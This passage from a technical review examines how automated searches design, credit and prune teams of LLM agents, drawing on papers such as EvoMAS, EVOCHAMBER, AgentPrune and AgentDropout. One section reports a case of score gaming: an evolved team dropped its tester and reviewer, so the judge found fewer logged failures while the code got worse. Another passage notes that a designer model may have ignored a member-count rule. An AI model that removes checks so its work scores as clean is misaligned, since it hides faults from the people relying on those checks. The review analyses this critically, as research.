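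The results for completeness depend partly on how the test defines it. The judge's instructions define a complete report as one that covers how the question was clarified, the data source, the analysis steps and the conclusions, which closely match the jobs of the four agents. A report made without the clarification agent can lose on completeness for not describing that stage, even if its answer is just as good.

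The researchers conclude that the agents are not redundant, because removing different agents caused different failures. Removing the discovery or analysis agent often left the system with no meaningful output, while removing either of the others mostly lowered the quality of the report. This is good evidence that the system needs data discovery and analysis, but weaker evidence that separate agents have to do them. The analysis agent has a dedicated environment for running code, and if the orchestrator couldn't use it, the failures after that agent's removal could come from losing the environment rather than the agent. Because the researchers removed only one agent at a time, they couldn't see whether any two agents substitute for each other, as the two solvers do.

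### Tracing contributions through the workflow

Removal and the Shapley value treat a team as a set of members, but a member's contribution can also depend on how the team is arranged. A solver that first reads another agent's solution may repeat a mistake it might have avoided working alone. Removing a member also changes what later members read, and they may take over its work. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore argues that attribution has to include the structure of the workflow. It calculates each agent's credit from a single completed run instead of rerunning smaller teams.

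A language model splits the messages of the run into separate pieces of content and identifies which earlier pieces each one depends on. The method then starts from every item in the output that earns points and works back to the agents that supported it. In one medical example, agent A extracts the symptoms from a patient's record and agent B infers a heart attack from them. Agent C recognizes the heart attack directly from the record. The diagnosis, worth 10 points, therefore needs

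$$(A \text{ and } B) \text{ or } C$$

The Shapley values for this formula are 6.67 for C and 1.67 each for A and B. Crediting each member with the drop in the team's score when that member alone is removed would give all three zero, because either route to the diagnosis is enough.

On 50 medical questions, Jiang and colleagues compared their method with exact Shapley values from all seven combinations of three agents. Kendall's rank correlation with the exact values, which is 1 when two rankings match completely, was 0.81 for their method and 0.58 for leave-one-out removal, which needed four times as many model calls. The result shows that the method can approximate ordinary Shapley values with few model calls. It doesn't test the argument about structure, because the agents worked independently and a later step combined their answers, so the order of work couldn't matter.

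Jiang and colleagues also tested four workflows in which agents build on one another's work. No correct division of credit is known for these workflows, so they compared the credit assigned to each agent with the damage caused by corrupting or removing it. The rank correlation averaged 0.87 for moderate or severe corruption and 0.81 for removal, but credit and damage can still differ sharply for individual agents. In the medical workflow, the agent that assessed risk received 38% of the credit but accounted for only 5% of the total loss under removal. The agent that chose the next step received 22% of the credit and accounted for 78% of the loss. This may be partly because later agents can reconstruct some kinds of missing work but not others.

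An agent with little credit can still do a lot of damage. In another workflow, several experts worked in parallel and a last agent merged and formatted their results. This last agent received little credit because it added almost no content, but the team's score fell steeply when the researchers corrupted the agent. Low credit therefore doesn't mean a search can safely give the job to a careless agent.

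The score varied even when the answers were fixed. Jiang and colleagues had a judge model mark the same answers three times at temperature zero, and its verdicts conflicted on 5% of the marking criteria for the full team and on 22% for at least one combination of agents. They left such criteria out of the main comparison, but a search that relies on a judge model has to work with them.

Their method assigns credit to the work that led to the team's actual answer. It can't show whether the team would have found an equally good answer without a particular member, and a search needs that information before it deletes one.

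### When the score rewards the wrong team

All these measures rely on the team score, so if the score counts the wrong thing, they will assign credit for the wrong thing too. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) at Berkeley encountered this problem in *Automating Algorithm Discovery*. They used OpenEvolve, a program that evolves code with a language model, to improve a software team of a coder, a tester and a reviewer.

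Their score was based on MAST, a list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, such as ignoring another agent's message or claiming success without checking. A language model reads the transcript of a run and marks the failures that it finds. A design with $F$ failures then scores

$$\frac{1}{1+F}$$

Under this formula, a member's value depends on how many failures the other members leave. Preventing one failure raises the score by 0.018 if the team had seven failures, but by 0.5 if it had one.

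The initial team had 38 failures over six programming tasks and scored 0.136. After 46 iterations the score was 0.50, which corresponds to about one failure per task. The search had made four main changes:

- It narrowed the prompts. The new prompt told the coder to write code and not to plan, review or explain.
- It added a verifier that uses ordinary code to check that the program and its tests are valid Python and that the tests mention one of the program's functions. The verifier doesn't run the tests.
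- It gave each message a specific recipient, so that a failed review went back to the coder and the tester.
- It had the reviewer check the syntax automatically before calling a language model.

These are sensible changes, but the score measures how orderly the transcript is, not whether the software works. A coder that stops explaining its code violates its role less often, even if the code is no better. Cemri and colleagues call the narrower prompts the most effective single change, but elsewhere in the same post they say the biggest gains came from verification and communication. They didn't remove the changes one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

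Cemri and colleagues did not list the number of agents among the things this search could change, although it did add a verifier. When they let the program choose the number and combination of agents, it deleted the tester and the reviewer and kept two coders. The score again reached about 0.5, but the code did worse in later tests. Without the tester and reviewer to check the work and report its faults, the transcript contained no failed checks for the judge to mark, and the faults stayed in the code.

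Suppose a team's transcript shows three failures with a tester and one without it. The team scores 0.25 with the tester and 0.5 without it, so the tester's removal value is −0.25. More questions or a better way of dividing the credit would not prevent the search from deleting the tester. With exact scores, the search would delete it even more reliably.

Cemri and colleagues recommend strict rules, such as requiring every design to include verification. That rule blocks this shortcut, but it also keeps a verifier in the team even if it does nothing useful. They also offer a template that scores a design 1 for completing the task and subtracts 0.25 for each failure. Under that score, a team that finishes the job with four recorded failures ties with a team that doesn't finish and records none. It would be safer to score the finished program on tests that the team can't see or change. Deleting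 the tester would then raise the score only if the program worked better without it.

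## Whether members become specialized

The search that deleted the tester and the reviewer ended up with two coders. Other searches started with copies of one agent and ended with teams that include a verifier, a decomposer or a planner. Researchers often call this change emergent specialization, but the phrase covers three different claims.

The weakest claim of specialization is that new role names appear, which anyone can check by reading the designs. A stronger claim is that the members behave differently, which can be checked in the traces. The strongest claim is that the team depends on the difference, so that its score falls when members swap jobs or when one agent does all the jobs on the same budget. Members can behave differently without the team depending on it, as Yang, Thakur and colleagues found for the first answers of their planner, executor and reviewer. The same may be true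 of GPTSwarm's seven agents with different titles, which were not compared with a team without titles.

### The roles that EvoMAS adds

The hand-made designs that seed EvoMAS contain many copies of the same agent. The majority-vote design has six identical workers and an aggregator that combines their answers, and the debate design opens with six identical debaters. Hu and colleagues describe three cases in which the designer model reorganized such teams.

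In the first case, a team had to evaluate deeply nested logical expressions. Five of the six workers made the same bracketing mistake when they translated the expressions into Python, and so gave the same wrong answer. The aggregator overrode the 5-to-1 vote because it ran the candidate expressions itself and found the right answer. After reading the log, the designer model replaced the team with a verifier and two solvers, which it set to different temperatures to make their mistakes less alike.

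The original team had already answered correctly, so a score for correctness did not favour the new one. The cost charge favours a smaller team only slightly, since the entire charge is about 0.9 points out of 100 at the average cost of a majority vote on BBEH-Mini. The judge model may have marked down the workers' faulty reasoning, but the more direct explanation is that the designer model identified from the log which step had led to the correct answer.

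Checking wasn't new either, since the aggregator was already doing it. Hu and colleagues write that no seed design had a verifier. None had an agent by that name, but their peer-review seed has agents that review solutions, and one of the seeds for software tasks has a reviewer and a tester. The designer model made checking a standing instruction, where the aggregator had done it only incidentally. That could still be useful, because an agent instructed to check should do so more reliably.

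The second case is a long arithmetic problem with newly defined operators. It asks for $A + B - C$, where finding the three values takes about 60 nested operations. The workers programmed the operators correctly but reached their limit of 4,096 output tokens before finishing. The designer model then wrote a decomposer that only splits up the problem, a sub-solver for each variable, and a combiner that does the final sum. These members produce different kinds of output, which is better evidence of different behaviour than their titles are. But each sub-solver also had a limit of 8,192 tokens, twice the old one. Showing that the division of labour helped would require comparing this team with a single solver allowed 24,576 tokens, the total for the three sub-solvers.

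On software tasks, the designer model removed roles. One seed team had five, and passed work from a product manager to an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality tester. Only the engineer edited the code, and it sometimes received contradictory instructions from the architect and the project manager and satisfied neither. The new team had three kinds of role: a planner, two or three workers who attempted the same repair, and a judge who chose among their attempts.

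Hu and colleagues report that typical seed designs use two or three types of roles and typical evolved designs use three or four, but they don't report how many teams these ranges cover. The teams also became much smaller, and removing five of six identical workers makes a team look more specialized without giving any member a new job.

EvoMAS also reports that the search tends to assign stronger reasoning models to verification. Swapping the models of a solver and a verifier would test whether this assignment matters, but none of its experiments swapped models, prompts or jobs. The closest result comes from 60 problems in the AIME mathematics competition, where most evolved teams had members that decomposed, solved and verified. EvoMAS solved 34 problems and the peer-review seed solved 31. A difference of three problems could easily be chance, and the teams differed in more than their roles.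 EvoMAS therefore supports the claim that members take on new role names and, in cases like the decomposer, that they behave differently, but it doesn't show that the teams depend on the difference.

### The score or the designer model

Selection could produce specialists if teams whose members happened to differ scored higher and left more descendants. In all three cases above, however, the designer model changed the roles in response to a fault or a useful step it found in a log. Language models are also trained on many descriptions of planners, reviewers and testers in human workplaces, so they can propose a verifier without an evolutionary search. EvoMAS also lists judge, moderator and aggregator as possible roles in its design template.

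EvoMAS's accuracy on software tasks also improved far more with a better designer model than with perfect marks. But accuracy doesn't measure specialization, and even the judge's imperfect marks were quite informative. A system where teams don't compete shows more clearly what a designer model can do by itself.

### Roles without a population

*Evolving Agent Teams* describes a system in which a supervisor redesigns one team at a time, so selection among rival teams can't explain the roles. The supervisor reviews the team's work at fixed intervals and whenever a run ends, then decides which roles the next team needs. A shared file system keeps the code, the reports and a document of lessons for the next team.

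The main task was to write a GPU kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, that performs an attention step in the language model DeepSeek-V3. The kernel's score is its speed divided by the speed of an expert-written kernel. Cao and colleagues document several of the redesigns.

| Team version | What had gone wrong | New roles | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A lone agent gave up on the fastest matrix instructions and wrote simpler code | A "disciplinarian" that blocks any change that avoids those instructions | 0.15 → 0.065 |
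| 6 | Three successive teams had failed at the same step | A debugger that works only on that step, and an optimizer that must leave it alone | 0.34 → 0.49 |
| 8 | Later teams had missed a recommendation in an old report | A "knowledge integrator" that combines all earlier findings | 0.50 → 0.51 |

The first of these changes cut the score by more than half. A search that kept only the fastest kernel would have discarded the disciplinarian's team. The supervisor kept its work because the kernel was the first correct one to use the faster instructions, and later teams built on it. The knowledge integrator's team gained only 0.01, but its findings let the next team complete a step that earlier teams had failed to complete, and a further 32% gain followed. Both roles helped mainly by raising the scores of later teams, which a program that scores each design separately would miss.

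Other invented roles included a challenger that disputed claims that no further speed-up was possible, and a "fresh-eyes" agent that retried approaches earlier teams had dismissed. Few of these roles were permanent. Once version 9 solved the main architectural problem, the supervisor went back to a single optimizer. On another task, which involved running a large language model on a Mac, the supervisor went from one agent to three and then two, and divided the work in six different ways.

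There is good evidence here that members behaved differently, because some had instructions that kept them from doing each other's work. In version 6, for example, the debugger established that its approach was a dead end, while the optimizer made 12 successful changes to the main kernel.

With equal token budgets, the evolving team reached 0.74 of expert speed and a single Claude Code agent reached 0.51, each in the better of two runs. The single agent's other run reached about 0.44, and two evolving-team runs in a separate comparison reached 0.72 and 0.69, so the gap is larger than the variation between runs. With more money and time, the team produced a kernel that was on average 1.2 times as fast as the production version of the expert kernel and faster on 36 of 47 workloads.

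To test whether fixed roles would have been enough, Cao and colleagues ran a team with a planner, a hardware researcher, an implementer and a profiler. It scored 0.31 in the experiment, although the paper's introduction reports 55% of expert performance. They ran this team once, with Claude Opus 4.7, while the evolving team and the single agent used Opus 4.6.

The fixed team's main delay shows how a division of labour can hurt. The fast matrix instructions need data in a particular layout, which the hardware researcher knew, but the implementer had written code that used a different one. The two agreed on other settings by message, but nobody compared the code with the requirement. Cao and colleagues argue that a single agent with both pieces of information would have spotted the mismatch. If the score of 0.31 is right, these members did different jobs and the team still did worse than one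 agent doing everything.

Cao and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.31 and 0.74 to the changing roles. But the evolving team also had a supervisor that read everyone's work, a growing record of lessons, and repeated fresh starts. A better control would keep all of these but let the supervisor restart only generalist agents. Results with newer models suggest that the benefit of the whole method depends on the task. In single runs at equal cost, the team's kernel for an AMD chip was 2.13 times as fast as the baseline, and a lone agent's was 1.65 times as fast. On an already optimized version of the Mac task, the speed-ups were 1.056 for the team and 1.047 for the lone agent.

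### Identical agents with a shared reward

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCHAMBER*, give the score a more direct part in creating specialists. They begin with 20 agents that have the same model, the same generic prompt and no memories. Tasks arrive in a stream, each with a label for its type, or niche. For every task the program picks a team of three:

- The leader is the agent with the highest estimated competence in the niche.
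- The second member combines high competence with a good record alongside the leader and a different profile of strengths.
- The third is an agent with little experience in the niche, which keeps the program from using only a few favourites.

The leader chooses how the team will work, for instance by voting or debate. All three members then receive the same reward $r$, and the program updates each one's competence $q_i(z)$ in niche $z$:

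$$q_i(z) \leftarrow 0.7\,q_i(z) + 0.3\,r$$

Every agent starts with a competence score of 0.5. If the first team in a niche succeeds, its members' scores rise to 0.65, and one of them will lead the next team. If the first team fails, its members' scores fall to 0.35, and an untested agent will lead the next team. A member's score can rise even when its own answer is wrong, as long as its teammates get the task right. Even if all 20 agents remained equally able, some would become leaders through early luck.

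The program also shares lessons unequally, through a procedure called CoDream. After a failure or a disagreement, the three members compare their attempts, propose lessons and criticize one another's proposals. The program copies the lessons that survive this criticism to agents whose competence in that niche is below the median.

Every ten tasks, the program can also change the pool:

- **Fork** copies an agent from the top 10% and has a language model rewrite the copy's description to emphasize its strongest subject.
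- **Merge** combines two agents whose competence profiles have a cosine similarity above 0.95, once each has done at least ten tasks.
- **Prune** deletes an agent that has scored below 80% of the pool's average for ten or more tasks in a row.

Another rule creates new agents for niches where no agent does well, and a fifth rule rewrites a strong agent's description to fit its main niche. So the agents start out identical, but the program includes explicit instructions to specialize them.

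#### How much the agents specialized

Zhang and colleagues report that four or five stable specialists emerge. Their stream of hard mathematics has five niche labels, one for difficult problems from the MATH collection and one for each of four years of AIME. The program selects the best agent under each label, so that rule alone would come close to producing a different leader for each. The AIME years are also doubtful niches. Zhang and colleagues note that all four are mathematics competitions, and take the separate leaders as a sign that the pool itself creates the specialization. But if the years require the same skills, an agent that leads on 2023 problems has no obvious advantage over the one that leads on 2024.

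They measure specialization by how concentrated leadership is:

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log N}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the agents' shares of leadership and $N$ is the number of agents. The index is 0 if all agents lead equally often and 1 if one agent always leads. Over three runs with different task orders, it averaged 0.131, 0.114 and 0.123.

Those averages are about what chance would give. Zhang and colleagues track leadership shares over a moving window of 32 tasks. If the index uses the same window and the pool stays at 20, picking every leader at random would give an average index of about 0.12, because 32 draws can't fall evenly on 20 agents. The index peaked at 0.31, 0.21 and 0.29 in the three runs. Values near 0.3 are unlikely by chance, so leadership probably did concentrate for a while. Even so, the most frequent leader on the difficult MATH problems led only 26%, 14% and 26% of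 them, and it was a different agent in each run.

The index also doesn't measure how agents solve problems. Their memories did diverge. In one run, seven agents wrote all 93 lessons, and three of those seven wrote 72. This makes it plausible that the agents behave differently, but an agent that joins more teams also has more chances to write lessons.

#### What the ablations show

The main ablations use a stream of 600 tasks from six benchmarks, with Qwen3-8B as the model.

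| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full EVOCHAMBER | 87.1 |
| Teams chosen at random | 84.7 |
| Voting on every task | 84.1 |
| No CoDream | 76.3 |
| Single agent | 81.9 |

Choosing teams at random comes closest of these to testing whether the team depends on its specialists, because the program then picks agents without regard to what each is supposed to be good at. It lowered the score by 2.4 points, and each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. Removing the operators that fork, merge and prune agents had an even smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 0.1 points in the first third of the stream, 0.7 in the second and 0.8 in the last.

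A test of pool size provides more direct evidence. On the hard mathematics stream, EVOCHAMBER scored 63.9% when it started with 20 agents and 62.8% when it started with three. Zhang and colleagues report that the smaller pool grew only when the AIME problems arrived. All three agents were therefore on every team and received every reward for the first 262 problems, so the program could not distinguish them. They still solved 74.0% of those problems, compared with 76.3% for the pool of 20 and 37.4% for a single agent. Most of the gain over a single agent therefore didn't require the program to identify specialists by their scores.

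Removing CoDream made the largest difference, and Zhang and colleagues credit its unequal sharing. But the ablation removes all sharing, so it doesn't compare unequal with equal sharing. In practice, CoDream classified most lessons as useful across subjects. Giving weak agents what strong ones have learned would also tend to make the agents more alike.

Two question-answering benchmarks account for the whole drop. Without CoDream, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 57.2% on HotpotQA and from 86.0% to 48.0% on DROP. A single agent scored about 80% on each. A pool that does this much worse than one of its agents probably has some other fault, perhaps in how it combines or formats answers. On a separate set of 30 mathematics problems, the pool without CoDream and a single agent each solved 19, and the full system solved 21.

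### Specialized teams instead of specialized members

A system can also keep different teams for different kinds of work. *EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) maintains a library in which each entry lists a team's candidate members and describes the work the team suits. For each task, a language model picks a suitable entry or writes a new one, and another model recruits some of the candidates and assigns their jobs. Each team builds up its own rules for passing work along, such as what the planner must receive before it can finish. Agents keep their skills when they move between teams.

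This differs from selection by team score because no numerical threshold determines which teams survive. Language models read the records of each task, revise the list of members and the rules, and decide whether to add a new team to the library. The agents have specialized roles from the start, so the experiments test whether organizing existing specialists differently for different tasks helps.

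All methods in the main comparison used GPT-5.6-Luna. When each system learned from one benchmark at a time, EvoTeam averaged 58.9 and Meta-Team, which adapts a single shared team, averaged 58.3. When the training tasks came from all four benchmarks in mixed order, EvoTeam rose to 59.6 and Meta-Team fell to 55.6. This fits the idea that lessons from one kind of task can interfere with work on another. In one example, a team that had learned to diagnose faults in code carried over a rule to report its findings and finish. On a task that required new code, following that rule would end the work before anyone wrote or tested the program.

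The ablations separate the library from the rules.

| Test | Neither | Library only | Library and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research) | 61.0 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| LOCA-Bench (work in office applications) | 55.8 | 58.3 | 67.1 |
| BeyondSWE (updating software dependencies) | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.5 |

The rules for passing on work added more than the library did in all three tests, and on the software task the library alone slightly lowered the score. The results on GAIA and LOCA-Bench are evidence that a system can benefit from keeping separate teams, which a search can't do if its designs become as alike as those in El and colleagues' evolutionary searches. These results don't show that individual members are irreplaceable. To test that, an experimenter would have to keep a team's rules and swap its members' jobs.

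### Isolating the effect of selection

To find out how much the score contributes, one could run the same designer model with true scores, shuffled scores and no scores. In the shuffled condition, the program would test each design as usual, then randomly reassign the scores within each generation before choosing parents. In the condition without scores, it would choose parents at random. All three searches would use the same seed designs, number of proposals and budget.

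The logs complicate this because they also contain information about success. The first version of the experiment should keep the logs and remove only the scores. Any difference between the conditions would then show what the scores add to what the designer model learns from reading about failures. A second version without logs would show how much that reading contributes. Each condition would need many repeated searches because results vary so much from one search to the next.

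El and colleagues came close to this control. They hid earlier designs and scores from the designer model, and the winning designs were about as good as those from the evolutionary rule. But they measured accuracy and how much teams differed from each other, not the roles within each team, and the program still used scores to pick the final winner.

The test of specialization is how much accuracy on fresh questions drops when members swap jobs, or when one agent does all the jobs on the same budget. If verifiers and decomposers appear just as often when teams are evolved on shuffled scores, the role names come from the designer model. If teams evolved on true scores lose more accuracy from a swap than teams evolved on shuffled scores, selection has made them more dependent on their division of labour.

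EVOCHAMBER needs a slightly different version of the test because its scores apply to individual agents. The program would shuffle rewards among tasks in the same niche before updating any agent's competence. If just as many apparent specialists still emerged, they would result from the rule for choosing leaders, not from differences in what the agents can do.

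## Whether redundant members are removed or kept

A search that scores whole teams has no separate step for removing members. It drops a useless member only when it selects a design without that member. Pruning methods instead start with a complete team and look for parts to cut.

### The test for redundancy

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Cut the Crap*, defined redundancy for message routes. Let $V$ be a team's members, $E$ its links and $\phi$ the team score. Some of the links are redundant if

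$$\phi(V, E') \ge \phi(V, E) \quad \text{for some } E' \subsetneq E$$

In words, a team with fewer links scores at least as well. The same test works for members if $V$ may shrink too.

Passing the test means that a smaller team is good enough, but, as with the two interchangeable solvers, it doesn't show which parts are useless. Noise also makes the test easy to pass. For example, deleting any one member of a five-member team with about 50% accuracy might truly lower accuracy by two points. If a program tests the full team and each of the five smaller teams on a separate set of 100 questions, at least one deletion will appear harmless about three times out of four.

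### Waste and useful backup

Members that do the same job are not necessarily wasted. Take three members that are each right on 70% of questions and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the vote is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time and decide by majority vote. If they always err together, the vote is also right 70% of the time, and two of them are redundant. If they err independently, the vote is right 78.4% of the time. Removing any one of them then lowers accuracy by 8.4 points, to 70%, if a coin toss settles disagreements between the remaining two. So none of the three is redundant, even if they all have the same prompt.

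Real teams fall in between. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, model this by assuming that some share of the failures has a common cause that makes all three members fail at once, while the rest are independent. For the team above, the vote is right 78.0% of the time if half of each member's failures are shared, and 74.7% if four-fifths are. Under this assumption, backup keeps most of its value until the members share nearly all their mistakes.

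The choice between removing and keeping redundant members changes when one member is much better than the others. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read saved web pages and list the official hazard statements for a chemical. On substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. A majority vote failed in 1 of 70. By the formal test, the two weaker models were redundant, because GPT-5-mini did at least as well alone. But a user who didn't know which model was best and picked one at random would have had a failure rate of about 18%. The runs covered only seven such substances, ten times each, which is too few to show whether the best model is more reliable than the vote.

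Backup can also be deliberate. Each time a team calls on a role, *HACO* (2026) sets how many candidate agents to activate for it.

Redundant members, however, can appear busy. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three workers shared a task suited to two. The agent that divided the work created overlapping subtasks instead of leaving the third worker idle. A trace would show three busy members, so only a deletion test could reveal that two were enough.

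### AgentPrune: cutting links

AgentPrune, the method in *Cut the Crap*, keeps every member and cuts only the links between them. It was inspired by an experiment in which four GPT-3.5 agents answered general-knowledge questions, and randomly deleting 10% to 30% of their links raised accuracy by up to 2.8 points.

The method treats a discussion as a graph in which some links carry messages within a round and others carry the previous round's answers into the next.

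1. Each link gets an adjustable weight. The program samples graphs, scores them and updates the weights with the same kind of estimate as GPTSwarm.
2. A penalty pushes the table of weights towards a low rank, which means that a few simple patterns can describe it. This discourages complicated arrangements but doesn't set the number of links.
3. After a short training period, on five or ten questions in some settings, the program ranks the links by weight and deletes a preset percentage from the bottom. The remaining graph then stays fixed.

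All the members stay, and each still reads the question and writes an answer, so the savings are mostly in what they read. On the HumanEval programming test, Zhang and colleagues applied AgentPrune to a team of five GPT-4 agents in a framework called AutoGen. The members read 36% fewer tokens but wrote 7% more. Written tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by only 17%. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.7%.

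The savings were larger with GPTSwarm, at 52% on general knowledge and 48% on HumanEval, but GPTSwarm's total includes a resource-intensive search over links. Accuracy changed by less than a point in both cases. The models tested are now several generations old.

### AgentDropout: removing members from rounds

*AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a team can have redundant roles as well as redundant messages, and that different rounds may need different members. Its method makes two sets of cuts.

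1. Every link starts with a weight of 0.5. The program trains the weights of the links within each round on 40 questions, using accuracy alone.
2. For each round, it adds up the weights of each member's incoming and outgoing links, and removes the member with the lowest total. The member may still take part in another round.
3. It resets the weights and trains them again on the smaller graph, this time including the links between rounds and a penalty like AgentPrune's. It then deletes the weakest links.

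The program never tests whether a removed member was redundant. The share to cut is a setting (10% or 20% in the main experiments), so the program always removes the lowest-ranked member, even if every member is useful. The ranking is also indirect, because useless links can keep high weights by chance, as in GPTSwarm.

With Llama 3 8B, the smallest of the three models tested, AgentDropout averaged 68.7% over six benchmarks, compared with 66.5% for AgentPrune and 65.7% for the full team. With the two larger models, it beat the full team by about one point. On Llama, AgentDropout's teams read about 30% fewer tokens than the full team and wrote about 16% fewer. Unlike AgentPrune, AgentDropout reduces the number of tokens written, because a removed member writes nothing in that round.

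Wang and colleagues also tried heavier cuts:

| Share of members and links cut (Llama 3 8B) | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 4.7 million |
| 20% | 68.7 | 3.3 million |
| 40% | 66.5 | 1.9 million |
| 60% | 66.3 | 1.3 million |
| 80% | 66.0 | 0.9 million |

Accuracy falls as more parts are removed, but even the team that lost 80% of its parts scored slightly higher than the full team. By the formal test, most of the team was redundant. This is likely because these tasks barely needed a team, since a single Llama agent that reasoned step by step averaged 65.6%.

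### Learned cuts and random cuts

If most of a team is unnecessary, a program can cut almost anything and still appear to succeed. Zhang and colleagues therefore included random pruning as a control when they retested GPTSwarm and four pruning methods. They call a setting "easy to prune" if random cuts preserve accuracy about as well as learned cuts of the same size. The pruning methods did only slightly better than random pruning across four tasks and five starting topologies with six agents.

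Wang and colleagues had found a larger advantage for learned cuts. AgentDropout's average fell from 68.7% to 66.7% when they removed members at random, and to 66.1% when they removed links at random. Learning only which members to remove gained 1.1 points over the full team, and learning only which links to remove gained 0.3, yet oddly, doing both gained 3.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that removing members may create new message paths that then need retraining, but the combined run may also have been lucky.

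Removing a member can also accidentally change the roles of those that remain. Zhang and colleagues describe a common way of building teams in which the software assigns roles from a list as it creates each member. If a pruning method removes the second member, each later member takes the role before its own, so the programming expert may become an inspector. The change in accuracy then reflects new prompts as well as a missing member. The retest avoids this by fixing each member's role in advance.

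Roles often affect accuracy more than links do. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) found that, in AgentDropout teams running on GPT-oss-20B, swapping the roles usually lowered accuracy more than swapping the links. Swapping the links lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average across five datasets, but by 5.4 points on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

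Moderate cuts still appear to preserve accuracy in recent work. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that removing 25% of links and 20% of members reduced token use by 25%, while average accuracy rose from 89.6% to 90.7%. Some of that gain may be luck, because this was the best of several settings. Removing 40% of members reduced token use by 43% but lowered average accuracy to 88.7%, mostly because of a 6.5-point drop on programming problems.

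### The shrinking teams of EvoMAS

EvoMAS teams shrink during evolution even though EvoMAS, unlike pruning methods, is not explicitly designed to cut members or links. Hu and colleagues report that the seed designs have 7 to 19 members and that evolved designs converge on 3 to 5. The number of links also falls, from 78 in the densest seeds to between 4 and 8 after evolution.

The debate design has 19 members because its file lists each of the six debaters once for each of the three rounds, plus a moderator. Its 78 links are 36 between the first and second rounds, 36 between the second and third, and six to the moderator. Going from 19 members to 4 therefore means fewer rounds as well as fewer debaters.

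Hu and colleagues attribute this shrinking to the logs the designer model reads, which show that many members use tokens without helping. They write that the model is free to add members and has no hard-coded preference for smaller systems.

One reason for doubt is that the reward charges for cost. At the default rate, the average charges in points out of 100 are:

| Design | BBEH-Mini (reasoning) | SWE-bench Verified (software) |
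|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Majority vote | 0.9 | 20.9 |
| Debate | 0.8 | 26.3 |

On software tasks, a debate must score 22 points higher with the judge than a single agent to receive the same reward. The reward the researchers chose therefore strongly favors smaller teams on these tasks. On reasoning tasks the required margin is under one point, so it can hardly explain the smaller teams there.

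Hu and colleagues also varied the penalty on BBEH-Mini. Making it a hundred times smaller, which nearly removes it, raised token use per question by only 5%. Making it a hundred times larger cut token use by 26% and lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 45.4%. The small increase supports their view that the penalty isn't what keeps teams small on reasoning tasks. But the token counts cover the whole search on each question, and Hu and colleagues don't report team sizes for this experiment.

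The step at which members disappear is also unclear, because the mutation and crossover rules keep the number of members fixed. If the designer model drops them when it adapts a stored design to a new question, it does so before the smaller team has been scored on that question.

However, the paper describes a three-member team produced by mutating the seven-member majority vote. The designer model may have broken the rule. The program rejects a new design if the file is malformed or lacks required fields, but the paper mentions no check on the number of members.

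Selection could still help small teams spread, because later questions can start from archived winners. Measuring this would require the number of members in each archived design over time, but Hu and colleagues give only typical ranges and describe a few cases.

The experiments with larger seeds suggest that the search doesn't reliably remove unnecessary members. If it did, adding an oversized design to the archive should barely lower scores, but adding the 14-member Croto lowered the BBEH-Mini score by five points, which is probably more than chance. Adding an 11-member design called SMoA lowered the score by 1.9 points, which is within the sampling error.

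The evidence is consistent with a designer model that reads a log, judges some members unnecessary and writes a smaller team. That is a kind of discovery, but one based mainly on the log and less on the score. Hu and colleagues did not directly test whether the missing members were redundant by putting them back into an evolved team and running it again.

### HyEvo: ordinary code in place of model calls

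Some necessary jobs don't need a language model. *HyEvo* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searches over designs that can combine language-model calls with ordinary code that the designer model writes. For example, code can check the format of an answer using almost no compute and with the same result every time.

HyEvo starts with a single model call, so the search has to add parts before it can remove any. It keeps two populations, called islands, and occasionally copies good designs from one to the other. Within each island, an archive sorts designs by their number of parts and by the share of parts that are model calls. It keeps the best design in each category, so a small design can survive without outscoring a large one.

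The reward combines accuracy, cost and speed:

$$R = 0.9\,S + 0.05\,U_c + 0.05\,U_t, \qquad U_t = \frac{1}{1 + t/60}$$

$S$ is the accuracy, $t$ is the running time in seconds, and $U_c$ is a similar term for monetary cost. Cutting a run from 139 seconds to 31 raises the reward by about 0.018, roughly as much as two extra points of accuracy would.

Xu and colleagues trace how the winning design for a set of competition mathematics problems arose. On one island, the search added code that checks the answer's format, and on the other, it split the work into analysis and solution steps. After a design moved between the islands, the designer model combined the two ideas. The final team calls a model to correct the answer only when the code finds a fault in the format, so it skips that call for most questions.

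With GPT-4o mini, HyEvo's team solved 53.9% of these problems at about $1.85 per thousand, while AFlow's solved 51.7% at $3.78. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, HyEvo scored 83.3% to AFlow's 81.5% and cost about a thirteenth as much.

HyEvo penalizes cost, while AFlow chooses parents by score and has no cost penalty in its selection formula. The penalty may not explain the difference between them, because HyEvo also writes its own code parts and protects small designs in its archive. Xu and colleagues tested versions without the archive's categories and without the designer model's written diagnosis of faults, but not a version without the penalty.

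### When size is free

No published study runs the same team search with and without a cost penalty and counts the members in the resulting teams. The closest evidence comes from an EvoMAS test that set the penalty near zero but counted tokens instead of members, and from comparisons between different programs. Meta Agent Search, which has no cost penalty, wrote longer code with almost every iteration, and its best ARC design kept two experts whose comments never reached another member.

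Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by mutation and crossover, has long had the same problem. Its programs tend to fill up with code that has no effect on the result, which researchers call bloat. One explanation is that there are many more long programs than short ones with the same behaviour, so if selection favours neither, random changes mostly lead to longer programs. Unused code can even protect a program, because random changes to it do no damage.

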